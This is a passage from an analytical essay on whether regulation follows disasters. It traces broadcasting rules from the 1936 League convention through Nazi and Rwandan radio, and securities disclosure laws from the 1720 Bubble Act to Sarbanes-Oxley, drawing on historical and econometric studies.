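Broadcasters had already tried to regulate themselves. The International Broadcasting Union, an association of mostly European stations, had a gentlemen's agreement on propaganda from 1926, and Germany and Poland made a similar agreement in 1931. The League of Nations built on both (Lommers, *Europe – On Air*, 2012). A committee of experts met in Geneva in February 1933 and recommended a treaty in general terms, with penalties only for serious violations.

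A real case arose within months. After the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, suspended parliament in March 1933, a Munich station began broadcasting speeches by the Nazi official Theo Habicht that urged Austrians to revolt. Much of Austria could hear them, sometimes more clearly than Austrian stations. Austria asked to see the scripts in advance, as the Union's rules recommended. Germany refused, saying it was only informing its own listeners. In 1934 each country's broadcaster threatened to leave the Union, and the Union decided to stay out of political disputes, as the German side wanted. That July, Austrian Nazis seized the Vienna radio studio and murdered Dollfuss in a failed coup.

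The treaty therefore came after some harm, but the harm had little effect on its content. Lommers finds that the final text included almost all of the recommendations the experts made in 1933, just before the Munich broadcasts started.

Governments adopted the *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937) in Geneva on 23 September 1936. Each state promised to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people anywhere to endanger the order or security of another member. It also had to prevent incitement to war against another member, ban harmful statements that the broadcaster knew or should have known were false, and correct false statements already broadcast. Stations had to check the accuracy of international news, especially in a crisis. Governments had to enforce these rules at home by writing suitable clauses into their broadcasters'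 charters and licences.

Twenty-eight states signed, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Germany refused to attend the conference, and the United States sent only observers. The League of Nations' *Final Act* does not list Japan among the governments. *Influence of Radio* (1936), in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, reported that Italy took a prominent part and then withdrew its delegation, and that Hungary declined to sign. Poland, whose memorandum had started the process, attended but did not sign either.

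The treaty took effect on 2 April 1938, three weeks after German troops entered Austria. Eleven countries had joined by then, seven of them from the British Empire, according to the United Nations' official record, *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. The Soviet Union had signed with reservations, and a British minister told Parliament in May 1938 that it had not ratified (Hansard, 1938). It ratified in 1983. By then Western governments were losing interest, and the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain left between 1982 and 1985. France explained that its new broadcasting law, which loosened state control, did not seem compatible with the treaty.

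The treaty's biggest weakness was its membership. Most of its promises applied only between members, as Viscount Cranborne, who had signed for Britain, explained in Parliament (Hansard (1937)). Germany was not a member, so it had no obligations to Britain under the treaty, and Britain could broadcast counter-propaganda to Germany as long as it avoided false statements of fact. Enforcement was also slow, because a state that objected to a broadcast had to try diplomacy before turning to arbitration or the international court in The Hague. Rather than rely on this process, Belgium declared that the treaty left intact any right to jam improper foreign broadcasts, and Spain reserved the right to stop harmful propaganda "by all possible means".

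Nordenstreng and Seppä judge the convention "too little too late", but an earlier treaty might not have done much more. Germany's democratic government would probably have signed in 1932, since it had accepted the agreement with Poland, but Hitler's government disregarded other treaties that Germany had signed, including the Locarno agreements of 1925. In 1933 it claimed that the Munich broadcasts complied with the existing standards. The convention came three years before the Second World War, so it is a counterexample to the claim that international rules come only after a catastrophe. It is also evidence that early rules don't help much if the states most likely to cause the harm can stay out.

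### Radio in the Weimar Republic

Germany had tried to control political radio at home long before this. Regular broadcasting began in October 1923, in a republic that had survived several attempted coups in five years. In November 1918 revolutionaries had taken over a Berlin news agency and wrongly announced that their side had won throughout the country, so officials knew that a single false report could be dangerous.

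Hans Bredow, the official in charge of German radio, wanted it to educate and entertain a divided population and stay out of politics, as the historian Heidi Tworek describes in her Atlantic article *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* (2019). Private companies ran the first stations. When they began to carry news, Bredow and his colleagues feared that it would incite uprisings, and reforms in 1926 and 1932 put content under direct state supervision. From 1926 the Post Office held a majority in the national broadcasting company, one state-controlled firm supplied the news, and committees of officials oversaw political programmes. The 1932 reform removed the remaining private shareholders.

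Tworek argues that these rules, which officials wrote to protect democracy, "played right into the Nazis' hands". In 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the new propaganda minister, took over a radio system that was already under government control, so he did not have to buy or close any stations. The new regime put Bredow in prison.

The argument is stronger for the 1926 reform than for the 1932 one. By the summer of 1932 the chancellor was Franz von Papen, who governed by presidential decree without a majority in parliament. On 11 June his government took half an hour of airtime a day for itself. According to the chronology in Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic*, the government had dissolved parliament a week before that decision under an arrangement with the Nazis, and three days after it agreed to lift the ban on their paramilitary force, the SA. A radio reform by that government is hard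 to describe as a defence of the republic, whatever Bredow hoped it would do.

Private ownership of radio might not have been safer. Tworek's *Policy Lessons from Five Historical Patterns in Information Manipulation* (2020) also describes Alfred Hugenberg, an industrialist who owned newspapers, an advertising agency, a film company and a news agency. He offered subsidies to struggling local papers if they subscribed to the agency, whose editors were required by contract to promote a nationalist line. Tworek thinks his business unintentionally prepared the ground for the Nazis. He could easily have gained control of a commercial radio network in the 1920s.

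### What German radio did to votes

The best evidence on whether the controls worked comes from *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015). The economists calculated radio signal strength in each part of Germany from the transmitters' position and power and the shape of the land. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception, allowing for other differences between them. If hills and distance affected voting only through radio, any remaining gap was radio's effect. Comparing radio owners with other people would have been misleading, because owners were richer and more urban.

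In German elections before 1929, when stations carried almost no politics, radio reception made no clear difference. After the government introduced political news that favoured its own side, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive the broadcasts. That effect reversed in the five weeks between Hitler becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933 and the election on 5 March, when stations broadcast campaign material for the Nazis. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long history and backfired where it had been weak.

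These results support part of Tworek's argument but complicate the rest. The state-controlled system did help the Nazis almost at once, but for about three years before that it had slowed them down. Newspaper bans apparently did not slow them, since Tworek reports 284 bans between 1930 and 1932, 99 of them on Nazi papers, with no measurable effect on readership. As she acknowledges, radio's contribution was also small compared with that of the Great Depression, street violence and the manoeuvres of conservative politicians. The lesson for regulators may be that it matters who appoints the controllers, because Bredow's rules gave that power to whoever held the ministries and contained nothing to stop a hostile government from using it.

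### Father Coughlin and the broadcasters' code

In the United States, the Radio Act of 1927 forbade the Federal Radio Commission to censor programmes but let it refuse to renew a licence. In 1931 it refused to renew the licence of a Los Angeles church station that Robert Shuler, a Methodist preacher, used to attack Catholics, Jews and city officials. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1932, reasoning that the commission had judged his past conduct and had not stopped him from speaking. A Jewish newspaper in San Francisco, now called J. Weekly, praised the decision.

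This method did not work on Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, because he owned no station and bought time on other people's. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but turned against him and backed a third candidate for president in 1936. His weekly audience may have reached 30 million. By 1938 he was spreading antisemitic conspiracy theories, and that November, days after the Kristallnacht attacks on German Jews, he told listeners that the Nazis were defending themselves against communism. The New York station WMCA refused to carry his next talk.

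In a 2021 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Tianyi Wang measured Coughlin's influence using a method close to that of Adena and colleagues. He compared counties with stronger and weaker reception of the priest's broadcasts, after allowing for how strong the signal would have been over flat ground. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by roughly two percentage points, too little to change the result of an election in which he won 46 of the 48 states. But places with more exposure were also more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German American Bund, and they bought fewer war bonds after the United States entered the Second World War.

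Neither Congress nor the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had taken over radio licensing in 1934, made a rule against Coughlin. Instead, the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code in July 1939 that told stations not to sell time for discussing controversial issues, except to candidates in elections. Most stations declined to renew Coughlin's contracts as they ran out, and he left the air in 1940. The code was voluntary, so it isn't regulation as defined here. But broadcasters held short licences from the FCC and had good reason to deal with the problem before the government did, so the threat of a law may have had some of the same effect as a law.

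### The Martian invasion that wasn't

On 30 October 1938 CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which told much of the story through imitation news bulletins. The next day's newspapers reported nationwide panic over an invasion from Mars. Senator Clyde Herring of Iowa called for a law to control such broadcasts. In December the FCC announced that it would take no action because CBS had promised not to use simulated bulletins that way again.

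The belief in a mass panic owes much to the psychologist Hadley Cantril's book *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), which estimated that six million people had heard the programme. In one survey, 28% of listeners had taken it for news, and about 70% of those had been frightened, which gives about 1.2 million people (6 million × 0.28 × 0.7). Every step of this calculation is doubtful. The survey took place six weeks after the broadcast, following weeks of headlines, so people could easily have misremembered what they had heard or felt.

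Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in Slate in 2013 that the panic was largely a myth. A ratings company telephoned about 5,000 households that night, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles or to a radio play. Most of the audience was listening to a popular comedian on another network. Newspapers also had a motive to exaggerate, because radio was taking their advertising. Some listeners were frightened, but there is little evidence that many fled their homes.

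The episode resembles the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe, in which repetition makes a danger seem more plausible. But the alarm produced no law. There were no deaths to hold hearings about, no bill had been drafted, and CBS's promise gave the commission an easy way to avoid acting.

### Rules without a disaster

The FCC's first important rule on political speech arose from a dispute over a licence. The Mayflower Broadcasting Corporation wanted the frequency of WAAB, a Boston station that had broadcast editorials supporting political candidates in 1937 and 1938. In January 1941 the commission let WAAB keep its licence because the station had stopped the editorials and promised not to resume them. It also announced a general principle that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate", although nobody had shown that the editorials had changed any votes.

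Many broadcasters disliked the ban, and in 1947 the commission decided to reconsider it. After hearings in the spring of 1948 it issued a new policy in June 1949, which became known as the Fairness Doctrine. Stations could now broadcast editorials, but they had to give reasonable time to controversial public issues and let listeners hear opposing views. The commission reasoned that because there were more would-be broadcasters than frequencies, those who got a licence held it on behalf of the public.

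In 1948 former employees of the station owner George Richards accused him of ordering slanted news, including hostile coverage of the Roosevelt family and of Jews. One of his stations was WJR in Detroit, where Coughlin's radio career had begun. The FCC had already called its hearings, so the scandal cannot have started the review, though it probably made the case for balance more vivid. Propaganda in Europe may have had a similar effect. Compared with the drug law of 1938 or the ship radio law of 1912, the review was routine administration, which is easy to overlook when people list laws and the crises behind them.

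It is unclear whether the doctrine prevented any harm. Critics thought it made stations avoid controversy, because a station that covered an issue also had to present other sides of it. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, and the commission dropped it in 1987, as cable television and new stations weakened the argument that scarce frequencies justified it.

### Rebuilding German radio after 1945

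In West Germany the rules came after a catastrophe, and the people who wrote them had Goebbels's system in mind. The British set up a single broadcaster for their zone in Hamburg, headed by Hugh Carleton Greene of the BBC, who copied the BBC's structure as a public corporation outside the government. The American military government declared in November 1947 that control of press and radio must be spread widely and kept free of government domination, and it rejected several German drafts that left too much power with ministers.

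By 1949 West Germany had several regional broadcasters, funded by a licence fee. Each had a council with members from groups such as churches, trade unions, universities and political parties. The council appointed the director, so a new government in Bonn could not replace the people running the stations the way Hitler's government did in 1933. The Post Office also lost the control over broadcasting that it had gained in the Weimar years.

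The catastrophe shaped these rules more directly than the *Titanic* shaped American radio law, since almost every feature addressed a weakness that the Nazis had exploited. Still, the corporation model came from Britain, where officials had created it without any disaster. The occupiers also chose the new system themselves, overruling many German politicians who would have preferred more state control. Foreign occupation removes the usual obstacles to a law, so this case is a poor guide to what an ordinary parliament would do after a catastrophe.

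Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who disliked the regional broadcasters' coverage of him, founded a national television company under federal control in 1960. The Constitutional Court stopped the company in February 1961, ruling that broadcasting was mainly a matter for the federal states and that the constitution's guarantee of free reporting did not allow the state to control a broadcaster. Political parties nevertheless gained a good deal of influence on the broadcasters' councils, which Greene had tried to prevent.

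### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on the air in Rwanda in July 1993. Hutu extremists close to the president, Juvénal Habyarimana, had founded it. The station mixed popular music and jokes with attacks on the Tutsi minority. After the president's plane was shot down on 6 April 1994, RTLM urged listeners to kill and sometimes broadcast the names and whereabouts of people in hiding. By July at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, were dead.

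RTLM's agreement with the Rwandan government, signed in September 1993, forbade programmes that incited hatred or violence. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, warned the station in November 1993 and again in February 1994, as Alison Des Forges describes in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), her history for Human Rights Watch. He could not enforce the agreement against a station whose backers included people close to the president, and soldiers killed him on the first day of the genocide.

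Foreign governments could have jammed the signal. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the small UN force in Rwanda, asked for this. Samantha Power's 2001 Atlantic article *Bystanders to Genocide* describes an American memo of 5 May 1994 in which the Pentagon advised against jamming as ineffective and expensive. A suitable aircraft would have cost about $8,500 an hour and needed protected airspace. At that rate, a hundred days of continuous flight would have cost about $20 million. Government lawyers added that jamming would conflict with international broadcasting agreements and the American commitment to free speech.

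The 1936 convention was still in force but did not help. Neither Rwanda nor the United States had joined it, and it mainly dealt with the effects of one state's broadcasts on another.

David Yanagizawa-Drott published the best-known estimate of RTLM's effect in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014. Rwanda is so hilly that one village might receive the station clearly while a ridge blocked the signal to an otherwise similar village. He compared how many people were later prosecuted for genocide crimes in villages with and without good reception, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, since men in villages with reception seem to have drawn in men from neighbouring villages without it.

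In 2007 the political scientist Scott Straus concluded that radio had a marginal effect. He had interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, most of whom said that neighbours, local officials or armed groups had recruited them face to face. He also found that much of the worst killing took place before the most extreme broadcasts. In *Civil Wars* in 2018, Gordon Danning criticised the 2014 study for inferring too much from where people could have heard the station and using too little qualitative evidence on what happened in those places.

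The number of perpetrators is another weak point. If the 51,000 attributed to the station were a tenth of the total, there were about half a million perpetrators, but Straus estimated 175,000 to 210,000. Prosecution figures count accusations, some of them probably false, and villages may have differed in how readily they accused people. The one-tenth share is therefore more reliable than the total, provided that radio reception did not affect prosecutions except by changing who took part. A 10% effect would also be compatible with most of Straus's interviews, since nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without the station.

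None of these figures existed when officials had to decide. Wang's study appeared 85 years after the election it examined, the study of German radio 82 years after Hitler's appointment, and Yanagizawa-Drott's 20 years after the genocide. Bredow, the diplomats in Geneva and the Pentagon had to guess how strongly radio affected people. The judges who tried RTLM's founders had no such estimate either. In 2003 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted the historian Ferdinand Nahimana, one of the station's founders. An appeals chamber overturned part of the judgment in 2007 but upheld his conviction for incitement over the broadcasts after 6 April 1994. Incitement to genocide is a crime whether or not anyone acts on it, so the court did not need to know how many people RTLM had persuaded to kill.

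## Do financial disclosure rules only follow crashes and scandals?

Falling share prices, which newspapers report, give finance a public measure of harm that radio propaganda lacks. If disasters drive regulation anywhere, they should do so in finance.

A disclosure rule requires a company that sells securities, such as shares and bonds, to publish specified information about itself. These rules regulate information directly, and traders have long paid extra to get information early. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, a 1997 essay on three centuries of English and American markets, the legal historian Stuart Banner describes agents racing back to England in the early 18th century with news of foreign wars, so that speculators could trade government debt before anyone else heard. In the winter of 1791–92, about a year after regular trading began in the United States, three express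 stagecoaches ran daily between New York and Philadelphia, and speculators sent agents between the two cities to profit from price differences. Traders were also among the first users of the telegraph and the telephone.

### Why faster news brought no new rules

Banner found no burst of regulation that he could plausibly trace to the telegraph or the telephone, although American states regulated securities a good deal in the 19th century. Faster ships and coaches had brought no new rules either. Falling prices did bring new rules. English share prices went through six long declines in the 18th century, and by Banner's dates Parliament considered new rules during or soon after five of them. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after that year's crash, and the federal acts of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929.

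In Banner's explanation, people have always distrusted share trading. Daniel Defoe said that "stock-jobbing", an old term for it, was another word for gambling. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1791 that ships lay idle while their owners gambled their capital on stocks. Such complaints do not change the law while prices are rising, because too many people are making money. When prices drop, many of those people become critics themselves, and a bill that had no chance the year before can pass.

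In Banner's account, investors don't want protection until they have lost money, whereas in Coffee's they want it all along but are too scattered to beat the industry's lobbyists.

If he is right, regulators should get more money after the market falls and less after it rises. Lohse and Thomann (2014), in *Are Bad Times Good News for the Securities and Exchange Commission?*, tested this on the SEC, which enforces American disclosure rules, from 1945 to 2007. They compared its budget, adjusted for inflation and divided by the number of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, with the previous year's return on shares. They estimate that a year in which shares return 17 percentage points more than usual lowers the next budget per stock by about 4% (0.23 × 0.17). Returns helped predict budgets, but not the reverse. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that fraud is most common in booms,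 when investors check less carefully. If so, the money tends to arrive after the agency needed it most.

In *Crisis-Driven Securities Regulation*, Green and Anand found a similar cycle in enforcement. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada brought more cases and ordered larger payments, though the number of British cases soon fell again.

Banner calls his rule a general trend and acknowledges that some sharp falls led to no regulation and some regulation came without a fall. He does not count these exceptions. His list shows no parliamentary proposal for one of the six English declines, that of 1758 to 1762. The most famous English law of the century is harder to reconcile with his rule.

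### The Bubble Act of 1720

Parliament passed the Bubble Act on 9 June 1720, and it became law two days later, before the South Sea Bubble burst. Shares in the South Sea Company peaked between late June and early August and collapsed in September.

From 24 June the act made it illegal to issue transferable shares or act as a corporation without authority from Parliament or the Crown, or to reuse an old charter for a different business. A royal proclamation in the Gazette, the government's official newspaper, set out the penalties. A broker who dealt in illegal shares would lose £500 and the right to trade, and a merchant whose business suffered from an illegal scheme could sue for triple damages. The proclamation's stated reason was that such schemes ruined unwary people and distracted others from honest work. The act controlled who could raise money from the public but did not require anyone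 to disclose anything.

The law's main beneficiary was the South Sea Company, which was taking over much of the national debt by persuading the government's creditors to swap their claims for its shares. A creditor with a £1,000 claim would expect ten shares if they cost £100 each but would accept two at £500, so the company had good reason to keep its price high. Several hundred new companies were competing with it for investors' money, and McColloch (2013), in *A Shackled Revolution?*, concludes that the South Sea Company's directors lobbied for the law to cut off this competition. Harris (1994), in *The Bubble Act*, found direct evidence of the company's involvement in contemporary sources and calls the law special-interest legislation. According to Paul, in *Politicians and Public Reaction to the South Sea Bubble*, the law also retroactively legalized some of the company's own share issues,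 whose legality had been in doubt.

Two other explanations have some support. One is that Parliament wanted the money it could charge for charters. McColloch objects that the authorities would have prosecuted people under the act if it had been a source of revenue, and they hardly ever did. But the same act chartered two marine insurance companies, each of which had promised £300,000 towards the king's debts. *New Evidence on the First Financial Bubble* (Frehen, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst, 2009) describes them as Britain's first publicly traded insurers and shows that their shares rose by a larger multiple that year than the South Sea Company's.

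The other explanation is that Parliament wanted to stop reckless speculation. McColloch rejects it partly because the act came before the peak, but the timing rules out only the crash as a motive. People could already see some harm. According to Financial History (2020), the London Journal reported on 11 June that several promoters had filled their subscription lists, shut their offices and got out of reach of the new law. Archibald Hutcheson, a member of the committee that drafted the act, was genuinely worried. He proposed a new regulator to control share trading, including the South Sea Company's, but lost.

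The act came before the crash, but the people behind it were mostly protecting a business, as the archbishop of Mainz had protected the clergy. It then helped cause the crash. On 18 August, under pressure from the South Sea directors, the authorities began legal proceedings against several smaller companies. Shares in those companies fell quickly, and many investors who had bought with borrowed money had to sell other shares too. By the end of the year South Sea stock was roughly back at the face value of the debt it had replaced. The historian Niall Ferguson nevertheless used the act in 2009 as the classic example of a law that tries to stop a crisis from happening again.

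The crash led Parliament to confiscate the estates of the company's directors. Parliament also considered rules on trading in the early 1720s, but it did not ban certain options and futures until 1734, more than a decade later and after another collapse.

### The British Act of 1844

Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in the summer of 1825, during a boom, when Banner would expect it to relax the rules. A banking panic followed that December, but the general law on companies did not change. Harris (2000), in *Industrializing English Law*, describes the legal framework of English business as remarkably stagnant from 1720 until 1844, even though the Industrial Revolution had transformed the businesses.

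The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, a standard example of the crisis theory, made companies register, file their prospectuses and present a balance sheet to shareholders. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2017) lists it as a law that followed widespread business failures and bankruptcies. It also followed a scandal at the Independent West Middlesex, a fraudulent insurance company that sold annuities to small savers until it collapsed around the end of 1840. The next year the Commons set up a committee on such companies. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, later took over the committee and turned its findings into the act.

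The act was reactive, but it came three years after the committee first met and almost two decades after the panic of 1825. Parliament made the act's accounting rules optional in 1856 and did not require public companies to file balance sheets again until 1907. Coffee's "Regulatory Sine Curve" describes this history quite well.

### Two centuries of scandals in 26 countries

Banner's evidence is a set of examples from two countries, while Hail and colleagues tried to count every corporate scandal and every new rule on company reporting or investor protection in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015. They searched leading newspapers, consulted histories and local experts, and found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations. They defined a scandal as behaviour that caused public outrage because it seemed legally or morally wrong, so an accounting trick could count even if it broke no law. They published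 the final version in 2018 as a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan of the study before anyone knew the results. This makes it harder for researchers to choose a method because it gives an exciting answer.

The count leaves out general financial crises, so it tests the claim about scandals but not Banner's claim about crashes. It also includes some written codes of self-regulation, which are not regulation in the sense used here.

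Hail and colleagues then ran what economists call a Granger test, after the economist Clive Granger. In simplified form, their model is:

logit P = a + b·S + c·R + controls

P is the chance that a country adopts at least one new regulation in a given year, and the logit function converts that probability into a number of any size. S is the share of the previous three years in which the country had a scandal, and R is the share in which it adopted a regulation. The constant a differs by country, and the controls are income and inflation. If b is clearly above zero, recent scandals help predict new regulation even after accounting for recent regulation.

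Scandals could improve forecasts of new laws without causing those laws. When a market falls, investors ask for their money back, which exposes frauds, and they also get angry and demand legislation. A fraud can reach the newspapers within months, while a law may take two years, so scandals would predict laws even if every law were a response to the falling market. Hail and colleagues partly addressed this by adding financial crises to the model, which didn't change the result, but they can't rule out every common cause.

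Across the whole sample, scandals made new regulation modestly more likely. In an otherwise average country, the chance of a new regulation in a given year was 16% if there had been no scandal in the past three years and 22% if there had been one in each of them. If regulation needed a scandal, the 16% would be close to zero. It probably overstates how often countries regulate without a scandal, because the newspaper search must have missed some scandals, especially early ones, and because some countries reacted to scandals abroad. But past regulation had a larger effect than past scandals, raising the chance from 15% to 31%. Much new regulation seems to continue or repair earlier regulation.

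The result is also fragile. When the model gives each calendar year its own constant to account for worldwide trends, Hail and colleagues say in one place that the link with scandals disappears and in another that it survives at the 10% level, so the evidence is weak either way. For accounting scandals and accounting rules alone, the link appears only in the model with the fewest controls.

In the pooled data, scandals predict regulation only between 1946 and the early 1970s. The standard examples of the crisis theory all fall outside that period: the British act of 1844, the American acts of 1933 and 1934, the creation of China's securities regulator in 1992 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

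There are several possible reasons. Before 1946 fewer governments had to answer to voters, laws often spread between countries through war and empire, and the surviving newspaper archives are thinner. After 1970 scandals were very common. Between 1970 and 2015 Britain had only six years without one and Japan had eight, too few to compare with the years with scandals. Regulators may also have begun to react faster, but the data aren't enough to tell whether they did or the test stopped working.

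When each country was tested separately, scandals significantly predicted regulation in 14 of the 26 countries, most strongly in Israel, Greece, South Korea and India. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only one or two such results. But the basic country tests leave out income and inflation, and both scandals and rules became more common as countries grew richer, which could make one appear to predict the other. The link was stronger in emerging markets than in developed ones, and it was absent in countries whose law follows the French tradition. Scandals probably do prompt regulation in some political systems, but not reliably enough to count as a general law of politics.

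Regulation also predicted scandals. With no new regulation in the previous three years, the chance of a scandal was 21%, and with one in each year it was 35%. The link was significant in 15 countries and clearly negative in none. Hail and colleagues give several explanations, which their data can't separate:

- Firms may move their misconduct to areas that the new rules don't cover. Before it collapsed in 2008, the bank Lehman Brothers used short-term loans that accounting rules let it record as sales, which made its debts look smaller.
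- A new rule can turn tolerated behaviour into a scandal. American companies used to treat bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business, until the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made them a crime. The SEC then brought 8 cases in the first ten years and more than 50 in the first twenty.
- Governments may pass rules and not enforce them.
- The rules may backfire, as the Bubble Act did.

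Foresight could also explain why scandals follow regulation. If a legislature sees trouble coming and passes a law too weak to prevent it, the data will show a regulation followed by a scandal. The finding is therefore poor evidence that regulation fails, though Hail and colleagues are right that it shows no sign of regulation reducing misconduct.

### The American sequence

Five American rules show how differently crises can matter even within one country and one field:

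| Rule | Crash or scandal shortly before | Text available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas "blue sky" law, 1911 | No crash since 1907, but complaints of small frauds | Only narrower state laws |
| Securities Act, 1933 | Crash of 1929; Kreuger's collapse in 1932 | British company law; failed federal bills |
| Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | The same crash | A Senate bill of 1914; stock exchange listing rules |
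| Regulation FD, 2000 | No crash when the SEC proposed it | Stock exchange rules on releasing news |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Falling market since 2000; Enron and WorldCom | Bills in both chambers; older proposals on auditors |

The state's bank commissioner, J. N. Dolley, devised the Kansas law to stop travelling salesmen from selling worthless shares to farmers. It let him bar a security if he thought the company's plans were unfair or unlikely to earn a reasonable return. Such laws became known as blue sky laws, from the joke that swindlers would sell plots in the blue sky. Within two years more than twenty states had passed one, most of them copying or adapting the Kansas text, and by 1931 every state but Nevada had one.

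The state securities laws passed before the Depression are the clearest American evidence that securities regulation doesn't need a crash. Legislators were reacting to fraud, but the losses were small and scattered, and states kept passing the laws in good years and bad. The laws also differed from disclosure rules, which let a company sell a bad investment as long as it tells the truth about it. Under the state laws, an agency commonly reviewed each investment and decided whether residents could buy it (de Fontenay, 2014).

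Roosevelt signed the Securities Act in May 1933, three and a half years after the largest stock market crash in American history. In March 1932 the Swedish match magnate Ivar Kreuger, whose bonds many Americans had bought, killed himself, and investigators soon found that he had forged assets. That November, voters replaced the president and gave the Democrats full control of Congress. Early in 1933 the Senate's investigator, Ferdinand Pecora, questioned the heads of the biggest banks in public hearings. The crash angered voters, but it took an election and a well-run investigation to get the law through Congress.

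The drafters could draw on earlier American bills and on British law. Members of Congress had introduced securities bills since 1919, and one passed the House in the 1920s before failing in the Senate. James Landis, one of the men who wrote the final House version, recalled in a 1959 article that he and his colleagues started from the British Companies Act and had a draft after a weekend's work. Britain had put that act together in 1929 from reforms that a committee proposed in 1926, when there was no crash to respond to. As with the ship radio law of 1912, the disaster created political support for a law that took much of its text from work done abroad in calmer conditions.

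The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required companies listed on stock exchanges to report regularly, not just when they sold new securities. A 1914 Senate bill had already proposed federal control of the exchanges, after a congressional inquiry into the power of Wall Street banks. The New York Stock Exchange already required financial reports from companies that wanted a listing, so part of the law made an existing private rule a legal requirement.

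Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", fits the crisis theory worst. Companies used to give important news to favoured analysts and big investors first. The rule requires a company that gives them important information to give it to everyone, at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate and promptly if it was a mistake. The SEC proposed it in December 1999, at the height of the internet boom, and adopted it in August 2000. Technology shares had fallen by about a quarter from their March peak by then, but the broader market was close to its record. There had been small scandals, such as one in October 1999 when the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch gave an analyst its disappointing sales figures before telling the public, but nothing on the scale of a crash.

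It is also an exception to Banner's finding about technology. In 1997 he expected computers to have little effect on how governments regulate securities. Three years later, the SEC argued that webcasts and conference calls had removed the old excuse for selective disclosure, because a company could now reach the whole public as easily as a dozen analysts. New technology had made a fairer rule practical, rather than causing a harm that required one. However, the SEC made the rule under powers that Congress had granted after the crash of 1929, and without them it could not have acted so easily in a boom.

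The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is nearly the opposite case. The energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in partnerships off its books, went bankrupt in December 2001. The House passed a fairly mild bill the following April. A Senate committee approved a stricter bill by Paul Sarbanes on 18 June 2002, but it was uncertain whether the full Senate would pass it. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $4 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush signed the final version into law on 30 July.

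Here the scandal clearly led to a faster and stricter law, but few of the law's ideas came from it. In 2000 the SEC tried to stop audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, but the firms lobbied Congress until the agency accepted a weaker rule. The new law imposed much of the original plan. Its requirement that managers and auditors report on a company's internal controls resembled a 1991 law for banks, which Congress had passed after hundreds of savings institutions failed. This is Romano's off-the-rack lawmaking, although the limit on consulting did address something that had gone wrong at Enron, whose auditor earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it.

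### Did the laws fit the crises?

Even when a crisis clearly comes first, politicians may explain it wrongly. In *Wasting a Crisis*, the legal scholar Paul Mahoney argues that lax regulation was not a substantial cause of the Great Depression and that most of the rules of the 1930s were ineffective or made things worse. He says politicians blame misbehaviour in the markets to keep voters from blaming the politicians' own earlier policies, and he sees the same pattern in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

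Mahoney also asks who gained from the Securities Act. Investment banks in the 1920s traditionally sold new securities in two phases, first wholesale to dealers and then retail to the public, but new competitors had begun to merge the two. According to an interview with the University of Virginia, Mahoney concluded that the act wrote the older model into law, which gave the major banks exactly what they wanted. John Morley, a Yale law professor quoted by UVA Law, credits him with showing that an act famous for transparency also imposed secrecy. Morley presumably means its limits on what a company and its bankers could say to investors before an offering.

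Others besides Mahoney suspect that state laws had similar beneficiaries. In 1991 Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued that small banks lobbied for the blue sky laws because shares were drawing away their deposits. Mahoney's later study of when states adopted the laws found signs of both this lobbying and the influence of the Progressive movement.

Paul describes a similar use of the crash of 1720. Towns such as Lancaster petitioned Parliament about a general deadness in business, but later historians have found little evidence of a wide economic slump. The petitioners had reason to exaggerate, because they might receive a share of the directors' confiscated property. Robert Walpole used the uproar to become the leading politician of his time, partly by shielding members of the court from charges of bribery.

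Even if Mahoney is entirely right about the Depression, that doesn't settle whether the disclosure rules were useful. Companies and banks did sell misleading securities in the 1920s, and a law against that would be justified even without a depression. The big banks' gains don't prove that investors lost, either. Radio companies profited from the ship act of 1910, and it still made passengers safer. When Mahoney discussed his book at the Cato Institute with Heidi Schooner, a scholar of banking regulation, they turned to the harm that a bank failure does to people outside the bank. That concern supports safety rules for banks much more than it supports disclosure.

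The evidence on whether disclosure works is mixed. In 1964 the economist George Stigler compared new share issues from before and after the SEC was created and found little improvement in what investors earned. Carol Simon's 1989 study found better returns on new issues outside the New York Stock Exchange, where buyers had done badly in the 1920s, and smaller pricing errors generally. De Fontenay wrote after eight decades of federal regulation that there was still no definitive answer.

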